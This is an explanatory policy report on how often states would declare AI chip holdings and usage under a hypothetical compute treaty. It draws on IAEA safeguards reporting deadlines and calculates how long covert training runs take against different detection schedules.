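# Reporting frequency and time lags in compute treaty declarations

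## What a compute declaration contains and when it is due

A compute declaration is a state's formal report to its treaty partners or a treaty body about its AI chips or the work those chips do. "Compute" means computing power. States already exchange similar reports about missiles and nuclear material. Researchers' proposals for verifying an agreement on advanced AI usually include self-reports. Any such agreement would have to specify how often a state reports and how old the figures may be when they arrive.

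### Why states might limit training runs, and why they would count chips

A developer builds a modern AI model in a training run, a long calculation that can keep thousands of specialised chips busy for months. The usual measure of a run's size is FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations that the chips perform. One FLOP is one operation. (FLOP per second, which is easy to confuse with it, measures a chip's speed.)

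Governments might want a ceiling on that total because they fear what the largest runs could produce. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, names two such dangers: easier access to weapons of mass destruction, and loss of human control over AI systems. It also explains that a government would hesitate to hold back alone because it could fall behind a rival, whose system might cause the same global damage anyway. Governments might therefore want a treaty, and ways to check that the other side is keeping it.

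The amount of compute used to train a model is only a rough measure of how dangerous it is. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, chose a compute ceiling as their example partly because the science of AI safety is so young. This makes it hard to specify the better rule, which would let developers proceed only with a convincing safety argument. They acknowledge that later agreements may have to cover inference (running a finished model to answer its users) or further training after the main run. Baker and colleagues add that a verifier could confirm that training a model took fewer operations than the limit and still not know whether the limit addressed the underlying danger. Changing the reporting schedule would not fix this, because the weakness is in the compute limit itself.

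*Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists of the UN Scientific Advisory Board, begins its case for counting chips with the growing need for compute. The amount used in frontier training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Unlike data and algorithms, which anyone can copy, chips are physical objects that an inspector can count and a government can withhold, and large clusters of them are hard to hide. One company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because a developer may be able to spread one training run across many small sites, while the chips all pass through a narrow supply chain.

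AI chips differ in performance, so a simple count would mislead. The H100-equivalent is a unit that counts each chip by its performance relative to one H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. A chip with half the performance counts as half a unit. The UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions operations per second, memory and the connections between devices as possible measures of performance, and two chips may rank differently on each. A treaty would therefore need to define performance and fix a conversion table before the first declaration. Otherwise, two honest states with identical chips could report different totals.

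### No compute treaty is in force

As of late November 2026, no treaty limits training compute or requires states to declare their chips. The United States and China, whose participation would matter most, have begun to talk about AI, but not about compute limits or chip declarations.

China's commerce ministry announced a first AI dialogue within the September trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After a summit in Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the exchange and set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House statement, reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses the Trump administration's name for AI, "Super Intelligence", and promises another exchange by November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda on 10 November as alerts about serious incidents,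 shared practices for testing models before release, and human judgment in command of the technology. The items listed in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) do not include limits on chips or training.

Even the incident channel was not yet operating in mid-November, according to Reuters reporting cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and, by Bessent's account, agreed that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains that understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

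Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the incident channel, both governments would first need domestic systems that require companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. A compute treaty would require the same steps in the same order, because a government can declare only what its companies tell it.

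President Trump has sent conflicting signals about anything more ambitious. He has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He has also said that he and Xi both want regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. For now the United States relies on export restrictions, which it tightened on 16 November to cover Chinese firms that rent chips in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Scher and Thiergart concede that strong export controls and very strong protection of American models against theft could together make an international agreement unnecessary, at least in the short term. Their work, like the rest of the research on verification, addresses the case where those measures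 fall short.

### Holdings and usage

There is no real treaty to draw on, so this section uses an imaginary state, Arcadia, as its example. Arcadia has signed a treaty that forbids any training run above 10^25 FLOP without the treaty body's permission. On 31 December 2029, its companies possess AI chips totalling 100,000 H100-equivalents. A delivery on 10 February 2030 adds 5,000, so the total on 31 March is 105,000. These totals are Arcadia's holdings, meaning the AI chips that a state or its companies possess on a given date.

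Usage is what the chips did over a period. A convenient unit is the chip-hour, which is one chip available for one hour. From January to March, Arcadia had 100,000 chips for 40 days and 105,000 for 50 days, for a total of 222 million chip-hours. If its usage declaration assigns 150 million of them to inference, 50 million to permitted training and 12 million to repairs and idle time, then 10 million, or 4.5 percent, are unexplained.

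Is 4.5 percent a rounding error? Assume that each H100-equivalent performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in practice. Then the missing hours amount to

10^7 chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 operations per second ≈ 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is more than the treaty's ceiling. Arcadia could have fitted a forbidden run into the gap. The speed and the ceiling are illustrative, but the lesson carries over to any state with many chips: the holdings figure puts an upper bound on what the state could have done, and for a large holder that bound lies so far above the limit that it rules out very little.

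MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work points out that most chips that run finished models can also train new ones, so somebody has to verify a government's claim that it uses its chips only for inference. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the organisation behind that work, and it argues that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone.) Scher and Thiergart propose "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a registry of its chips' activities, the verifier tests whether the registry is accurate, and the data centre then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. They admit that this last step is hard with most methods of telling one kind of work from another.

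Holdings are much easier to check than usage. Inspectors with access to a data centre could count chips with existing tools. Holdings change only when somebody builds, moves, sells or scraps chips, whereas usage can change within the hour. A treaty might reasonably set a different timetable for each.

### One quarter in Arcadia

Arcadia's treaty requires a declaration every three months. The first declaration of 2030 has a cut-off date of 31 March, meaning that its figures are correct up to that day. The previous cut-off date was 31 December, so the reporting interval, which is the time from one cut-off date to the next, is three months.

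The treaty allows 30 days after 31 March for companies to send in their records and officials to add them up, so Arcadia delivers its declaration on 30 April. This 30-day delay is called the reporting lag. A lag may also be deliberately longer than the clerical work requires, so that the information is out of date before others see it.

Two more reports are due within the quarter. The first is an event notice, a report triggered by a change rather than due on a fixed schedule. Arcadia receives 5,000 chips on 10 February and has seven days to report them, so the treaty body learns of the delivery by 17 February, 72 days before it would have received the quarterly declaration. The second is an advance notice, a report due before an activity starts. An Arcadian company plans to start a large run, which the treaty body has permitted, on 15 March. The treaty requires 30 days' notice, so the report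 is due on 13 February. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a version of advance notice in which developers notify a government or an international body before they train a highly capable model, and the companies that supply the computing power verify the notice before they grant access.

The delay between the start of an activity and the first declaration that should cover it is at least the lag and at most the reporting interval plus the lag. Under Arcadia's quarterly schedule, an activity that begins on 31 March can appear in a declaration 30 days later. One that begins on 1 January, just after the previous cut-off date, has to wait 119 days, until 30 April. Frequent reports therefore achieve little if they come late. A monthly declaration with a six-month lag would be less timely than Arcadia's quarterly one.

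Suppose Arcadia starts a training run on 1 January that the treaty forbids, and hides it from the verifier (the treaty body or state that checks declarations). If the run takes 80 days, it finishes by 22 March, 39 days before the first declaration that should list it.

### Why a declaration needs independent checks

Arcadia would leave the run out of its declaration. A declaration does not by itself reveal cheating, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board states that self-reporting does not replace external oversight and verification.

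Until 30 April, Arcadia's government has broken the treaty quietly. On that date it must either disclose the run or sign a false figure. Others can check a false figure against inspectors' counts, the chips' activity logs, suppliers' delivery records, foreign intelligence and Arcadia's later declarations.

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's work into two parts. The first is to confirm that the state used its chips as declared and within the rules, and the declaration provides the claims to check. The second is to rule out undeclared uses, either in known data centres or on hidden chips. The declaration helps in known data centres, because the declared uses have to account for the chip-hours available there. It does not help with chips that Arcadia never admitted to owning, so the verifier depends on supply records, intelligence and people willing to talk.

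Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification that do not rely on the state's word: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The last three could start with relatively little preparation, though their effectiveness is uncertain. States could probably circumvent the technical layers until much more research is done. Scher and Thiergart also judge that most of the mechanisms they survey need years of development, but they think that inspectors' physical access can often substitute for the missing technology. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects a verification system to begin with self-reporting, audit trails that are hard to falsify, or both, because sophisticated on-chip checks would take a few years to reach enough of the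 world's chips. A first compute treaty would then rely most on declarations in its early years, when they would be hardest to check.

A due date also lets other states identify when a party has failed to declare. Baker and colleagues observe that states could presume a serious violation when a party refuses to cooperate with verification, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, and that a treaty could make the refusal a procedural violation in its own right. If Arcadia sends nothing by its 30 April deadline, its partners know on 1 May that it has missed an obligation, regardless of what they know about its chips. Without a deadline, Arcadia could keep promising the figures indefinitely.

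### The conflict over timing

Arcadia's partners might respond to the 80-day run by demanding weekly declarations with a lag of two days. To hide another run, Arcadia would then have to file a false declaration within nine days of starting it, and the verifier could look for contradictions while the run was still under way. Detection time, the time from the start of a violation to its discovery, could still be long if the false declaration were hard to disprove.

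The same schedule would give Arcadia's rivals a nearly live account each week of how much computing its law-abiding companies were using for training. The UN Scientific Advisory Board calls this kind of problem the "transparency-security tradeoff" and considers it most acute where basic facts such as location or computing capacity could reveal other strategic secrets. A state that expected to lose such secrets might refuse to sign, or sign and report as vaguely as the text allowed. A longer lag would ease its worry, but would also give a covert run more time before the first declaration that should mention it.

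## How nuclear safeguards set their reporting and inspection cycles

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar choice of intervals since the 1970s. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out checks, called safeguards, to verify that states do not divert civilian uranium and plutonium to bombs. States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept safeguards under agreements that follow an IAEA model text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements* (INFCIRC/153). The model text sets the objective as the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, but defines neither phrase.

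According to Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the agency's numbers came from an advisory group of technical experts, which worked on them for several years and submitted its estimates in 1977. The group offered them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements, and the agency accepted them as such.

### From conversion time to inspection dates

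The calculation starts with the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material at which the IAEA can no longer rule out that a state could make a bomb. For plutonium, it is 8 kg.

Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal components of a weapon. The estimate in the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) pessimistically assumes that the state already has every plant it needs, has rehearsed the process with dummy materials, and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. It excludes the time needed to move the material to the plant and to assemble the device.

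The agency uses the conversion time to derive a timeliness goal, its target for the longest time between a diversion and its discovery. An earlier edition of the glossary, which Cochran quotes, states that detection time should correspond approximately to conversion time and lists three timeliness goals. The 2022 edition still ties inspection frequency to timeliness goals, but its chapter on safeguards concepts gives no figures for them, so the last column below comes from the earlier edition.

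| Material the state starts with | Significant quantity | Conversion time (2022 glossary) | Timeliness goal (earlier glossary, quoted by Cochran) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233, as metal | 8 kg plutonium; 25 kg uranium-235; 8 kg uranium-233 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds, mixtures or scrap | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
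| The same materials in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20 percent enrichment; thorium | 75 kg uranium-235 (or 10 t natural or 20 t depleted uranium); 20 t thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The times lengthen down the table because the state has to do more work to turn the material into a weapon. Irradiated fuel has been inside a reactor, and a state must separate the plutonium in it from highly radioactive waste before using the plutonium. Uranium below 20 percent enrichment, meaning that less than 20 percent of it is the isotope uranium-235, must be enriched further before it counts as weapon material.

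The last step turns the goal into an inspection schedule. A one-month goal implies about twelve inspections a year, a three-month goal four, and a one-year goal one. In the yearly inspection, which is the most thorough, the operator counts and measures everything in the plant and inspectors verify the result. This can reveal a slow diversion of many small amounts. The inspections in between, which the IAEA calls interim inventory verifications, are meant to catch a state that takes a bomb's worth of material at once.

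Conversion time is not the only thing that determines how often inspectors come. The model agreement also caps their effort, using a unit called the effective kilogram, which does for nuclear material roughly what the H100-equivalent does for chips. One kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, the weight is multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A site with five effective kilograms or less gets at most one routine inspection a year. A large plant that handles plutonium gets at most

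30 × √E person-days of inspection a year,

where E is its stock or its yearly throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is greater, and the ceiling never falls below 450. A plant with 900 kg of plutonium can therefore expect up to 900 person-days, and a plant with four times as much can expect only twice the inspection. Cochran adds that tight resources and resistance from member states kept actual inspections below the frequency that the goals called for.

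### What states report, and how late

Two documents require most of the figures that inspectors check. INFCIRC/153 covers nuclear material. The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement based on a 1997 model, covers the surrounding activity: research, the manufacture of nuclear equipment, the buildings on a site, and exports of specialised goods. The final column below gives the longest possible gap between a change and the deadline for reporting it.

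| Report | What sets it off | Deadline | Longest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial report | The agreement enters into force | 30 days after the end of that month | – |
| Inventory change report | Any change in a month | 30 days after the end of the month | 60 days |
| Material balance report | A physical inventory | 30 days after the inventory | About 13 months, if inventories are yearly |
| Special report | A possible loss above an agreed limit, or an unexpected change in containment that makes removal possible | Without delay | – |
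| Additional Protocol, initial declaration | The protocol enters into force | 180 days | – |
| Additional Protocol, annual update | The end of a calendar year | 15 May | About 16 months |
| Additional Protocol, quarterly declaration | The end of a quarter, for exports of specified equipment and non-nuclear material | 60 days after the end of the quarter | About 5 months |

In this report's terms, an inventory change report has a reporting interval of one month and a reporting lag of up to 30 days. A special report is an event notice, which a state must send as soon as it believes that nuclear material may be missing or that a seal or barrier no longer works.

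Reporting lags in nuclear safeguards depend on how quickly the thing being reported can change and how much harm a change could do. Someone can move a drum of plutonium out of a building in an afternoon, but a research programme or a factory changes over years, so a 16-month-old figure about it may still be useful. A compute treaty could make the same distinction, with a short lag for chip transfers and a long one for a state's research institutes or factory sites.

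Two smaller rules are worth copying in a compute treaty. Under the Additional Protocol, a state with nothing to report for an item should write "nothing to declare" on that line, and a material balance report is due even for an area that held no material. Both rules put an explicit claim on record, so an inspector who later finds undeclared material can show that the state made a false declaration rather than just failed to file one.

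The IAEA used to let states with very little nuclear material sign a protocol that suspended most of their safeguards obligations. These states reported imports and exports once a year, but did not have to submit an initial report on what they held or admit inspectors. In 2005 the agency's board recognised this as a weakness. The revised protocol restores the initial report and inspections, and is not open to states that have decided to build a nuclear facility. Any compute treaty that exempts small chip holders will have the same weakness, because the treaty body would have to rely on a state's own claim that its holdings were small.

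### One shipment, from the loading dock to the ledger

Suppose Arcadia, the imaginary state from the previous section, also makes reactor fuel. In March 2030 it sells 2,000 kg of uranium enriched to 4 percent to a neighbour, Illyria. Both states have safeguards agreements modelled on INFCIRC/153, which require advance notice of shipments above one effective kilogram. This shipment amounts to 2,000 × 0.04² = 3.2 effective kilograms.

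Arcadia plans to pack the uranium on 20 March, so its notice is normally due two weeks earlier, by 6 March. The notice gives the expected quantity and composition, the destination, the dates, and the point at which Illyria becomes responsible for the material. Splitting the sale into small consignments would not avoid the notice, because the threshold applies to the combined total of all shipments to the same state within three months. IAEA inspectors may measure and seal the uranium, but they may not delay the transfer.

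The uranium leaves on 25 March and arrives on 8 April, when Illyria takes responsibility for it. Illyria must announce the delivery by that date, and inspectors may watch the unpacking. Arcadia has until 30 April to send the inventory change report that removes the uranium from its account. Illyria's change happened in April, so it has until 30 May to report adding the uranium to its own account.

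The IAEA's records may therefore not show where the shipment is for up to 66 days after it departs. Once both reports are in, the agency compares them, which it calls transit matching, and it sends states the results twice a year. If Arcadia declared 2,000 kg and Illyria weighed 1,990, the missing 10 kg would appear as a shipper/receiver difference that somebody has to explain. Both governments would have to file false reports to keep the shipment out of the accounts. Chips also pass from a seller to a buyer, and they are easier to reconcile because each one is a separate item.

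These reports are bookkeeping and still have to be verified. If Illyria's plant takes its physical inventory on 30 September, the material balance report is due by 30 October. If inspectors verify the inventory on the same day it is taken, the IAEA usually issues its conclusions by 29 November. Arcadia and Illyria will have reported the transfer within about two months, but independent confirmation that the plant's material is accounted for takes eight months. A treaty that set a deadline only for declarations would leave the longer delay, for verification, unregulated.

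### Near-real-time accountancy

The yearly balance is a subtraction. The IAEA takes the opening stock, adds receipts, subtracts shipments and other removals, and compares the result with what is physically there:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + increases − decreases) − closing stock.

This is the same calculation that produced Arcadia's 10 million unexplained chip-hours. For countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the result should be zero, and the IAEA treats anything else as a sign of a problem. For liquids and powders, some discrepancy is normal because no measurement is exact. Chip holdings are countable like fuel assemblies, but chip usage is closer to powder because measuring it depends on meters, logs and a judgement about what counts as idle.

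At a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent fuel, the expected error in a balance is about 1 percent. Cochran describes a pilot plant that processes 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year. About 1 percent of that fuel is plutonium, so the plant handles about 800 kg of plutonium a year. An error of 1 percent is then 8 kg, or one significant quantity. A commercial plant ten times larger would have an error of ten significant quantities a year. Cochran estimates that its operator could divert enough plutonium for a bomb over about a month without the IAEA noticing.

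Near-real-time accountancy is the response to plants of this kind. The operator keeps detailed records of its stock and every change in it, with the uncertainty of each measurement, and makes them available to the IAEA almost as they arise. The agency can then close material balances far more often than once a year. In the large plant just described, about 670 kg of plutonium passes through each month, and 1 percent of that is 6.7 kg, just under one significant quantity. Because each balance covers less material, the uncertainty in kilograms is smaller even with equally accurate instruments, and inspectors can tell roughly when a discrepancy arose.

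The method has limits because some plutonium is always inside the pipes and tanks of a working plant, and the operator has to estimate whatever it cannot measure. Small thefts could also go unnoticed if each fell within the error of a monthly balance, so the agency also adds up the discrepancies over several periods.

Fuel factories use a related arrangement in which the operator sends figures on receipts, work in process and shipments to a secure electronic mailbox, for example daily. Inspectors then arrive at short notice on random dates and compare the plant with the latest entries. Because the operator files its figures before it knows whether inspectors are coming, it cannot adjust them to suit a visit. Random visits also make it harder to hide a shortage by borrowing material from another plant during an inspection.

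The state still submits its own monthly and yearly reports alongside these daily figures. The IAEA gets detailed but provisional data quickly from operators, and a slower declaration from the government, which is legally responsible for it. A compute treaty could also collect the two separately.

### Code 3.1 and the meaning of "early"

Every deadline so far concerns material that already exists. Under INFCIRC/153, the state is to provide design information for a new plant "as early as possible" before nuclear material enters. The date is set under Code 3.1 of a technical annex called the Subsidiary Arrangements.

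The original Code 3.1 required states to submit preliminary design information 180 days before nuclear material entered a plant. If a plant took five years to build, the state could legally leave it undeclared for the first four and a half, and satellite images of the construction would not have shown a violation. In 1992 the IAEA's board approved a modified code, under which the state must report as soon as it decides to build the plant or authorises its construction, whichever comes first. This makes secret construction a violation years before there is any material to divert.

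Iran's case shows what happens when a state tries to return to the old rule. Its safeguards agreement, reproduced in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974), entered into force in May 1974. Iran accepted the modified code in 2003, then announced in 2007 that it was returning to the 180-day version because its parliament had never ratified the change. The IAEA replied that neither side could alter an agreed arrangement alone. The wording of INFCIRC/153 supports the agency's position, since it allows changes to the Subsidiary Arrangements "by agreement". In September 2009 Iran disclosed an enrichment plant that it was building near Qom. Iran considered the notice early because no nuclear material had arrived, but the agency considered it late under the modified code. Iran applied the modified code again under the 2015 nuclear deal and stopped in February 2021,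 when it also began to withhold monitoring data.

So the number of days in an advance notice may matter less than the event from which the treaty counts them. Arcadia's duty to report a training run 30 days before it starts resembles the original Code 3.1, because by then the data centre is built and the chips are installed. A duty to report when a government approves the data centre, or when a company orders the chips, would resemble the modified code. Compliance would be harder to check, because outsiders can see a delivery but can seldom tell when a decision was made. Negotiators would also be wise to put the trigger in the treaty itself and state how, if at all, a party may withdraw from that provision, since in 2007 the IAEA had the better legal argument and still did not get the information.

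### The dispute over the one-month goal

A state may need 7 to 10 days to turn plutonium metal into weapon components, yet the goal in the table for discovering the loss is a month. Cochran, then a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, calls this puzzling. He considers the conversion estimate sound and tests it against the Hiroshima bomb. He infers from production records that Los Alamos received the last of the bomb's uranium in mid-July 1945 and made it into finished parts in nine days or less.

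If inspections follow a fixed schedule, a state can time a diversion to fall between them. Suppose inspectors come every 30 days and it takes ten days to turn diverted metal into weapon components. A state that removes the metal the day after a visit will finish the components almost three weeks before the next visit, so the chance of discovery in time is zero. If the inspectors came on random days instead, still 30 days apart on average, the chance of a visit within those ten days would be 1 − e^(−10/30), or about 28 percent. Cochran quotes a real example from the arms control specialist Marvin Miller. Inspectors visited uranium enrichment plants for several days each month, and an operator could have fed in undeclared uranium after they left.

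Cochran also thinks three weeks is too long for compounds, because a small laboratory could reduce several bombs' worth of plutonium to metal in a few days. He argues that in a country with a declared reprocessing plant, the estimate for spent fuel should be no longer than the one for separated compounds, since the state could take plutonium that the plant has already separated. His organisation also wants the significant quantities for weapon-usable material cut by a factor of about eight. That would lower the figure for plutonium to 1 kg, which is well below the measurement error of even a pilot plant.

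The IAEA's assumptions partly explain why its one-month detection goal is longer than its estimate of conversion time. The estimate assumes that a state has already finished all its preparations in secret. A state that still has to build a workshop or test its explosives needs longer, so detection within a month may be soon enough. The IAEA also claims to provide only "credible" rather than absolute assurance, and expects the risk of discovery to deter states even where it cannot guarantee discovery in time. INFCIRC/153 also requires it to keep routine inspections to the minimum that effective safeguards allow. These points justify some gap between the estimate and the goal, but they do not show that a month is the right goal.

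Since then the IAEA has moved away from fixed goals, more to improve coverage than speed. In the early 1990s it learned of undeclared material and activities at undeclared locations in states that had accepted full safeguards. More frequent inspections of the declared plants would not have found them. The Additional Protocol followed in 1997, and with it a new finding called the broader conclusion. To reach it, the agency evaluates everything it knows about a state and concludes that all nuclear material there remains in peaceful activities. It first drew this conclusion for a state in 1999.

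A state with a broader conclusion can have integrated safeguards, with fewer checks at some facilities. The earlier glossary allowed longer timeliness goals for such states. If a state has no undeclared facility for processing diverted material, a ten-day delay in detecting the diversion matters much less. The yearly declarations under the Additional Protocol, though slow, therefore help reduce the need for monthly inspections.

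Under the State-level approach, which the agency began to develop in the early 2000s, analysts map the steps by which a particular state could obtain weapon material. They then choose the type and frequency of inspections to give a set probability of detecting a step within a set period. The 2022 glossary accordingly defines detection time as the time available for detecting a step on such a path. The analysts also consider how complete and punctual the state's reports have been, and INFCIRC/153 has always listed promptness among the criteria for inspection frequency. A state that reports on time may therefore receive fewer inspections, which is a useful incentive for any treaty to offer.

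The tailored method deals with Cochran's complaint that one timetable ignores what a country can already do. It does less about another of his objections, which is that even a goal of ten days would leave no time to act. The agency's staff have to write a report for its board, the board has to refer the case to the UN Security Council, and governments then have to apply pressure. Shortening the inspection interval cannot help if the response alone takes longer than the conversion. For detection to prevent the violation, and not merely record it,

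reporting interval + reporting lag + time to verify + time to respond

must be shorter than the time that the violator needs to finish. In a compute treaty, the counterpart of conversion time is the length of a covert training run.

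## How quickly a covert training run could finish, and what interval would expose it

Nuclear experts have to estimate conversion times from what they know of chemistry and metalworking. For compute, one line of arithmetic gives the equivalent figure:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilization).

Utilization is the share of a chip's top speed that goes into useful training. The chip loses most of the rest waiting for data from memory or from other chips. An H100 has a top speed of about 10^15 operations per second. At 40 percent utilization, a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s takes

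10^26 ÷ (10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days.

Ten times the FLOP takes ten times as long, and ten times the chips takes a tenth of the time:

| Size of run | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 1 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 4 years | 145 days | 14 days |
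| 10^27 FLOP | 8 years | 289 days | 29 days |

A cheating state would seldom use every chip it owns, because its companies' customers would lose their service and complain, so the speed of a covert run depends on how many chips the state can divert. Arcadia's treaty caps training runs at 10^25 FLOP, and an 80-day run of that size needs about 3,600 chips, less than 4 percent of Arcadia's holdings. Baker and colleagues' proposals cover only uses of thousands of chips for multiple months, so this run is near the bottom of their range.

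Adding chips shortens a training run without changing the chip-hours it uses. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, or 3 percent of the 222 million available to Arcadia in the quarter. Only about 34 million are available in a fortnight, so if Arcadia finishes the run in three days, it has to explain away a fifth of a fortnight's computing. If it spreads the run over 80 days, the gap in each fortnightly declaration is under 4 percent, about the same as in a quarterly one. Fortnightly reports therefore make a fast run much easier to detect, but help little with a slow one.

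The formula covers only the main calculation. It leaves out preparing the data, small trial runs and any further training afterwards. Utilization also tends to fall as more chips share one run, so the seven-hour figure in the table is optimistic for the violator. A verifier would still be unwise to rely on these extra weeks, because Arcadia could prepare its data and run its trials without breaking the ceiling before starting the forbidden part. The IAEA makes the same pessimistic assumption about bomb-makers.

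### Measured runs and current clusters

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models and the hardware behind them, has collected the lengths of training runs since 2010. The table lists four large runs and the time the formula gives for each on 100,000 H100s.

| Model | Released | FLOP | Actual length | Same run on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 95 days | 6 days |
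| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google DeepMind) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 100 days | 14 days |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 89 days | 11 days |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 90 days | 101 days |

Training Grok 3 took about 17 times as much computing as training GPT-4, but slightly less time. Developers have mostly used their extra chips to train bigger models rather than to finish sooner. A government hiding a run would have strong reason to finish sooner instead, so the three-month figure is not a safe minimum.

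The formula implies that training Grok 3 used about 113,000 H100s. That fits xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which according to Epoch AI grew from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 200,000 in February 2025. This agreement is weaker evidence for the formula than it looks, because when a developer does not publish the FLOP total, Epoch AI may estimate it from the hardware and duration using the same formula.

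The dataset's newest entry is from July 2025, so the dataset provides little evidence of how long training runs in 2026 have lasted. The largest run Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

How long could a patient violator take? In a separate analysis, Epoch AI finds that frontier language models spend about 1.4 times longer in training each year, but that runs beyond roughly nine months stop making economic sense. The reason is that a developer who starts early is stuck with old methods and old chips. Suppose that technology improves by a factor g every year and that the model has to be ready on a fixed date. A run of L years then starts with technology g^L times worse than it would have at the finish, so its value is proportional to

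L × g^(−L), which is greatest when L = 1 ÷ ln g.

Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and hardware performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold. Multiplying these gives g = 4.05, so L = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's central estimate (its range is 6 to 14 months). A state with a fixed stock of hidden chips gains nothing by waiting for better hardware. Its g is only 3, and its best run length is about 11 months. Even a run that long could start just after one yearly cut-off date and finish before the next, so yearly usage declarations would be of little help in catching a run while it was under way.

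Clusters have grown much faster than training runs have lengthened. The record for a single site reached 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 and, by Epoch AI's count, has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI projects 1.4 million for Colossus 2, xAI's newer site, in 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle as the largest site in November 2026 by the power it can already draw, about 1,037 megawatts, compared with about 800 for the city of San Diego. Nobody could hide a site of that size for long, but a covert run could use a small share of a declared one.

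### From a run's length to a reporting interval

A run that starts just after a cut-off date stays out of the declarations for the full interval plus the lag. The verifier then needs some time to compare the declaration with other evidence, so in this worst case,

detection time = reporting interval + reporting lag + analysis time.

A quarterly declaration with a 30-day lag and 15 days of analysis gives a total of 91 + 30 + 15 = 136 days. A fortnightly declaration with a three-day lag and four days of analysis gives 14 + 3 + 4 = 21 days. The analysis times are guesses, since no treaty body has done this work. The quarterly schedule exposes Arcadia 107 days after the 29-day run ends, and the fortnightly schedule exposes it eight days before the end, with about a quarter of the computing left.

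Shortening the interval alone would not fix the quarterly schedule. Its lag and analysis together take 45 days, longer than the whole run, so Arcadia could file a declaration every day and still finish training before the run was exposed. The longest interval that exposes a run before it ends is the training time minus the lag and the analysis time. If the partners also need time to respond, their response time is subtracted too. With a week for the response, the 29-day run allows an interval of 29 − 3 − 4 − 7 = 15 days, so the fortnightly schedule fits with a day to spare, although a week is very fast for governments that have to agree on what they have seen.

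Arcadia can hide a run for slightly longer than the worst-case formula gives by starting just before a cut-off date. If it starts two days before, the next declaration should cover those two days, but the missing chip-hours may be too few for the verifier to notice. The run then stays hidden until the following declaration. If the verifier can only detect a gap of at least d days' chip-hours, detection can take almost d days longer.

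For a run that starts on a random date, the wait until the next cut-off date is equally likely to be anything from zero to a full interval. The verifier exposes the run in time only if that wait is shorter than the training time minus the lag and the analysis. So

chance of exposure before completion = (training time − lag − analysis time) ÷ interval,

where a negative result counts as 0 and a result above 1 counts as 1. The next table applies this to four schedules. Its columns correspond to run lengths that have already come up: three days, two weeks, 29 days and the three months that developers have usually taken.

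| Schedule (interval + lag + analysis, in days) | Worst-case detection time | 3-day run | 14-day run | 29-day run | 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly (91 + 30 + 15) | 136 days | 0% | 0% | 0% | 49% |
| Monthly (30 + 10 + 7) | 47 days | 0% | 0% | 40% | 100% |
| Fortnightly (14 + 3 + 4) | 21 days | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Weekly (7 + 2 + 2) | 11 days | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

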